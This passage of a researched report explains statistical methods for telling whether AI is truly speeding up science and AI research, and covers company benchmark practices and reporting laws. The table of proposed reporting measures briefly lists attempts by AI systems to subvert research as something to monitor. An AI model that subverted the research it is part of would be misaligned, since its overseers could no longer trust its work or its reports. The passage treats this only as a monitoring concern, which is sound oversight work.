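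The newest study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), tests whether topics have become less diverse within each discipline and whether the structure of papers changed after 2022. It uses the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health and the life sciences. As its title indicates, the changes so far do not amount to a transformation. But the data end in 2025, before the large jump in AI's mathematical results.

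### Patents and disruptive work

Patents seem closer to the economy than papers, since a company pays to file one and an examiner has to judge the invention new. But patent offices often take years to decide on an application and normally publish it 18 months after filing, so a surge of inventions in the summer of 2026 would become visible in early 2028. That is still early for medicine, where Aitken (2024) finds that 11 to 16 years pass between the first patent filing or first human subject and the launch of a drug.

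The number of patents also depends on business strategy. A company may protect a single drug with a dozen patents to keep rivals away, or keep a manufacturing method secret and file nothing. Companies also collect patents to use in licensing negotiations. AI makes applications cheaper to draft, so patent counts could rise for the same reason as paper counts.

Some researchers try to measure how far a paper or patent changes its field. The usual measure, the disruption index, looks at which later works cite it and which cite the older works it was based on:

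disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite only the new paper, B the number that cite both it and its sources, and R the number that cite only the sources. A paper that makes its sources unnecessary scores close to 1, and one that mainly reinforces them scores close to −1. With F at 60, B at 20 and R at 20, the score is 0.4.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption of both papers and patents had fallen for decades. Critics replied that much of the fall came from gaps in the data. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, no later work can be counted as citing its sources, so B and R are zero and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers, which makes older work look more disruptive. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline is real.

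AI may also distort the score by changing how people cite. Suppose 20 later papers cite the original sources as well because a search tool listed them. F falls to 40 and B rises to 40, so the score drops from 0.4 to zero although the paper itself has not changed. Kusumegi and colleagues find that researchers who adopt language models cite more books and more recent, less-cited work. The index also needs several years of citations, so it could not give an early warning even if everyone agreed on how to calculate it.

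### Sturdier counts

Better measures would count things that are hard to produce just by writing more, such as a drug's first trial in people. Before starting one, a company has to pay for laboratory and animal tests and persuade a regulator that the trial is reasonably safe. Analysts could count all new drugs entering Phase I, whether or not they are labeled AI-designed, and divide by spending on discovery. That would avoid arguments about labels and distinguish cheaper discovery from bigger budgets.

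They should also follow each year's group of drugs through Phase II. If twice as many drugs enter trials but the success rate halves, patients get no more working drugs than before. Detecting a higher success rate will take time, though. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from the industry's 29% by the two-standard-error rule requires about 4 × 0.29 × 0.71 / 0.11² ≈ 68 drugs with final Phase II results. If AI doubled the rate to 58%, ten would be enough.

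Materials science and chemistry have no regulator to impose a comparable test, but independent laboratories could repeat a random sample of results. Suppose a laboratory reports 50 new materials in one year and 100 in the next, after buying an AI system. Outsiders try to make 20 from each year and succeed with 18 from the first and 9 from the second. The estimated number of real discoveries is 45 in both years, even though the reported number doubled. Repeating 40 results is slow and earns little credit, but it costs much less than repeating all 150. The laboratory would also have to publish its recipes, not only its totals.

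## How to tell a lasting shift from a burst or from higher spending

Replication can show that a laboratory made 50 new materials in a year, but not why the number rose. The laboratory may have become permanently faster, or it may have spent more, used up a stock of easy targets or had a lucky year. The same question comes up with theorems, drugs and AI models, and the same few tests help answer it.

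### Testing for a break in trend

Analysts usually start by checking whether two trend lines fit a series much better than one. If the series grows by a steady percentage, they plot its logarithm, which turns the growth into a straight line.

If a laboratory gave its staff a new AI model on a known date, they can use the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the readings before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than luck would usually produce:

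F = [(E₁ − E₂) / 2] / [E₂ / (n − 4)]

E₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, E₂ is the sum with two, and n is the number of readings. The 2 and the 4 come from the two adjustable numbers in each line, a level and a slope. If 24 monthly readings give an E₁ of 12 and an E₂ of 8, F is 2 / 0.4 = 5. Luck alone would push F above 3.5 about one time in 20, so most analysts would accept the break. This threshold assumes that one month's luck does not carry over to the next. If good months come in runs, luck alone produces high values of F more often.

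The test is stricter when nobody named the date in advance. The analyst then calculates F for every plausible date and keeps the highest value, which can easily be large by chance. The threshold therefore rises to about 6, and an F of 5 no longer counts as a break. The search also has to skip the first and last few months, because two or three points are too few to fit a reliable line. This means it cannot find a change that happened last month.

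*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI models with that of human experts, ran such a search on a score called the compute multiplier. It found a break in December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and has doubled every 3 months since. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months if the date of the break is treated as uncertain, and 2.3 to 4.8 months if it is fixed. Even with a doubling time of five months, the multiplier would be growing almost three times as fast as before, so the finding of a speedup does not depend on the exact date.

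The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points that models gained on the ECI before the break, and with every 4.6 points after it. Faster general progress does not fully explain this change, because the number of points per doubling would have stayed the same if taste had only kept pace with general ability.

These tests look back over a series. To detect a shift early, an analyst can instead use CUSUM, a running sum of deviations that factories use to notice when a machine drifts. Each week, the analyst calculates how many standard deviations the new reading is above the old average, subtracts 0.5 to allow for chance variation, and adds the result to the sum. The analyst resets the sum to zero if it falls below zero, and treats a sum above 4 as an alarm.

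| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

No single week in this example reaches two standard deviations, but the alarm sounds in week 8. With these settings, a lasting rise of one standard deviation triggers the alarm after about eight readings on average. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 340 readings, or every six and a half years with weekly data.

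### How long a faster trend stays hidden

Suppose a measure of AI ability used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. After t months, the new trend is above the old one by a factor of

2^(t/4) / 2^(t/7) = 2^(3t/28)

If each reading may be off by a factor of 2, the gap exceeds the error once 3t/28 is greater than 1, which takes about nine months. This assumes the old trend is known exactly. If the starting point could also be off by a factor of 2 in the opposite direction, the gap has to exceed a factor of 4, which takes almost 19 months.

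The size of the error matters just as much. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate, and an error of that size would hide the same change for 23 months. Averaging four readings with independent errors would reduce a factor of 2 to about 1.4 and cut the wait to under five months. But models that take the same test share many errors, which averaging does not remove.

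### Why short series mislead

Very different predictions can fit the same few data points. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares METR's exponential curve for time horizons with a model that adds up S-shaped curves, one for each major technology. The S-shaped model fits the existing points more closely, but it has more adjustable numbers, so the comparison is not rigorous, as the paper notes. The curves differ mainly in their predictions, with METR's rising ever faster and the other leveling off unless a new breakthrough arrives. The second curve levels off because that assumption is built into the model.

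Close correlations are also easy to find in small samples. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, checked how well various scores predict models' time horizons. FrontierMath, a mathematics test, did best, with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their own index, the ECI, reached 0.85. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations are much easier to get with so few.

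One safeguard is to run the same test on dates when nothing important happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) looked for breaks in how the public responds to AI innovation, treating each month of 2022 as a possible break. Four months had milestones, including the launch of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. February, a placebo month, got the highest score, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th of 12. Another measure in the same paper did peak around ChatGPT's launch, so something may have changed that the break test could not date. Anyone who claims that a particular AI model started an acceleration should show that its release date scores higher than ordinary dates.

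### False alarms from watching many indicators

Watching more indicators raises the chance that one of them will jump by luck. If each of 12 independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

An unchanged indicator on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker would rate as at least mild evidence 20% of the time. With that chance for each indicator, the figure is 93%.

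An analyst can compensate by making each test stricter. Allowing each indicator a 0.4% chance of a false alarm brings the chance of at least one false alarm back to about 5%. But a single indicator then has to rise by 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.6, which takes about two and a half times as much data. The analyst can instead wait until several indicators rise together. If nothing has changed, the chance that at least three of the 12 give false alarms at once is only about 2%.

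That 2% depends on the indicators being independent, and measures of research rarely are. If the 12 indicators form two groups of six, and those within each group always move together, the chance of any false alarm falls to about 10%. But every false alarm now comes from six indicators at once and looks like strong agreement. For example, a company that buys more agent time will probably see agent hours, agent spending and lines of code rise together. An observer should count these as roughly one piece of evidence.

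Fixing the threshold in advance also prevents researchers from choosing one to suit the data. Ho and colleagues set theirs at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The largest break they found, in April 2024, was a 1.95-fold acceleration, just below the threshold. A researcher choosing afterwards could have picked 1.9 and reported that the break met it. Epoch AI's later figures, which cover more models, put the break in September 2024 and the acceleration at 2.3-fold, so both the date and the size of a recent break can change as data accumulate.

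A threshold also needs a fixed measure and a fixed baseline. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for AI-driven research at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. If progress were measured in ECI points, the 2.3-fold jump of 2024 would already have met that threshold, although the jump came with reasoning models and not with AI doing the research. OpenAI's threshold is a model that helps each researcher as much as an excellent mid-career engineer would have in 2024. This is probably why its staff poll compared the latest model with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

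### Three checks on the explanation

Once a break is well established, three checks help to explain it.

| Check | Higher spending | A burst | A lasting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress per unit of real input | Flat or falling | Rises, then falls back | Rises and stays above its old trend |
| Pace after the easy work is done | Stays up while the money lasts | Returns to the old rate | Stays up |
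| Steps that AI does not do | Speed up at once if the budget covers them | Change little | Produce more as better work reaches them |

**Research productivity is progress divided by real input.** Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as the growth of spending minus the growth of input prices. Suppose a company splits its research budget evenly between staff and compute, then doubles it. If wages rise by 10% and compute gets 40% cheaper, its input prices fall by about 19%, since √(1.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.81. Its real effort has therefore grown about 2.5-fold. If progress has also doubled, research productivity has fallen by about a fifth, but it would appear unchanged without the price adjustment.

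**A burst looks like a lasting shift until the easy work is done.** If a new tool brings 200 old problems within reach and a team solves an extra 20 a month, the burst lasts ten months. The running total stays higher for good in both cases, so the monthly rate is the better way to tell them apart. Success on problems posed after the tool arrived can give an earlier answer, because those problems were not part of the old stock. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm improve most with AI's help, because some have little room left to improve.

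**One test is whether output also rises in the steps AI does not do.** In a laboratory where AI writes the analysis software but people choose the questions and run the physical tests, confirmed results should eventually increase if the software is making research more productive. If only the amount of software grows, a bottleneck has blocked the gain. If teams that hardly use AI speed up in the same month as everyone else, a bigger budget or a general reorganisation is a more likely cause than AI.

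### Experiments inside companies

An experiment can separate causes that always move together in ordinary data. Cunningham and colleagues want one that assigns staff and compute at random. A company with 20 teams could run it by randomly choosing five teams to get more staff, five to get more compute, five to get more of both and five to stay as they are.

Noise is a problem as well as cost. If output varies between similar teams by 40%, the estimated average effect of extra staff would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The standard error would be twice as large, 36 points, for the more interesting question of whether staff and compute achieve more together than their separate effects would suggest, because the answer depends on differences between groups of only five teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the number of AI agents instead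 of people. A company can double a team's agents overnight and remove the extra ones a month later, although extra agents may not affect a team in the same way as extra colleagues.

The cheapest option, the survey of managers, could test Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which weights researchers at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. If the rule is right, managers should expect about 46% more progress from doubling the number of researchers and about 37% more from doubling compute.

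The median answers in OpenAI's staff survey roughly equate losing 40% of headcount with losing 30% of compute. Under the same kind of formula, that would imply weights of about 0.41 for staff and 0.59 for compute, nearly the reverse of the rule's weights. But respondents were judging a three-month loss, and losing people temporarily may do less harm than losing them for good, so the result is a reason to ask managers directly rather than a better estimate.

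### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If managers set a target of 60%, teams could meet it without any improvement in the agents by keeping the hardest tasks for themselves. For example, if the agents could complete only one of the hardest 25 tasks in every 100, giving them only the other 75 would raise the reported rate to 60%, because they would complete 45 of those.

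Comparing a targeted measure with related ones can show when a gain is confined to the target. Ho and colleagues predicted each model's benchmark scores from its overall ability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code. Focusing on code is a sensible business choice, but the same comparison would also identify a company that had trained its models for one particular test.

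Selective publication is harder to spot. If a company tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, it still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If it publishes only one false alarm, readers cannot know about the other 19 measures. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruitment, and to omit some weak ones.

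Safety thresholds can create the opposite incentive. A company that must adopt expensive safeguards once its pace of research doubles has a reason to prefer an estimate of 1.9 times. Anthropic's estimate in August was just below two. Outside reviews such as METR's are most useful when an estimate is this close to a threshold, though the closeness does not show that the company skewed the figure.

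### Whether the law requires any figures

Some of the companies want reporting to be compulsory. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a US law under which developers would publish reports on how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Developers could remove trade secrets from these reports. They would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, and certified outside assessors would check the measurements. OpenAI repeated the call for compulsory public tracking in September and November.

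The proposal also serves OpenAI's interests, because the federal law would override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the proposal for presenting a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites as a list of obligations. An agreed method of measurement is an obvious prerequisite, and OpenAI's blueprint says that policymakers "currently lack reliable ways to measure progress". Without an agreed method, each company would probably choose its own measure if reporting became compulsory.

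Existing laws appear to require no figure on the speed of research:

- **California** requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to Chan and colleagues.
- **New York** will require published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in The Paypers.
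- **Illinois** will add annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).
- **The EU** requires some disclosure of training compute, which is an input.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it assesses and reduces risks, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. A company could include a figure on research speed in such a document, but it would choose which figure. In September OpenAI promised to keep publishing its figures "even without such a requirement", which suggests it knew of no law that already required them.

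### Cost, secrecy and industry totals

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with four measures, and they rate how practical and commercially sensitive each one is. The table adds a fifth from their longer list, compute efficiency, which tracks how much less compute a given level of performance requires each year.

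| Measure | How practical to collect | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute between uses | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Compute efficiency (not among the four) | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |

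None of the four recommended measures shows how fast research is going. Compute efficiency comes closest and is the least sensitive of the five, so a government that wanted a single figure on speed could reasonably start there.

The objection about cost is strongest for measures that need new work. To estimate compute efficiency accurately, a company might have to train extra models it will never use. Detecting subversion takes engineers and compute, and software that tracks researchers' time raises privacy concerns. Capital's share costs much less to measure because companies already keep the accounts. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argues on OpenAI's behalf that safety rules should cover only the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, which would spare small firms the expense.

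Secrecy is a more serious problem. How a company divides its compute, for example, reveals its resources and priorities. Industry totals protect this information only if enough companies contribute. If only two do, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

Industry totals can also hide one company pulling far ahead, which is the change a government most wants to detect. If four equally large companies each use 10% of their compute for internal AI agents and one raises its share to 30%, the industry figure rises only to 15%. The figure would be the same if all four rose to 15%, so a regulator would need each company's confidential figures to tell the two cases apart.
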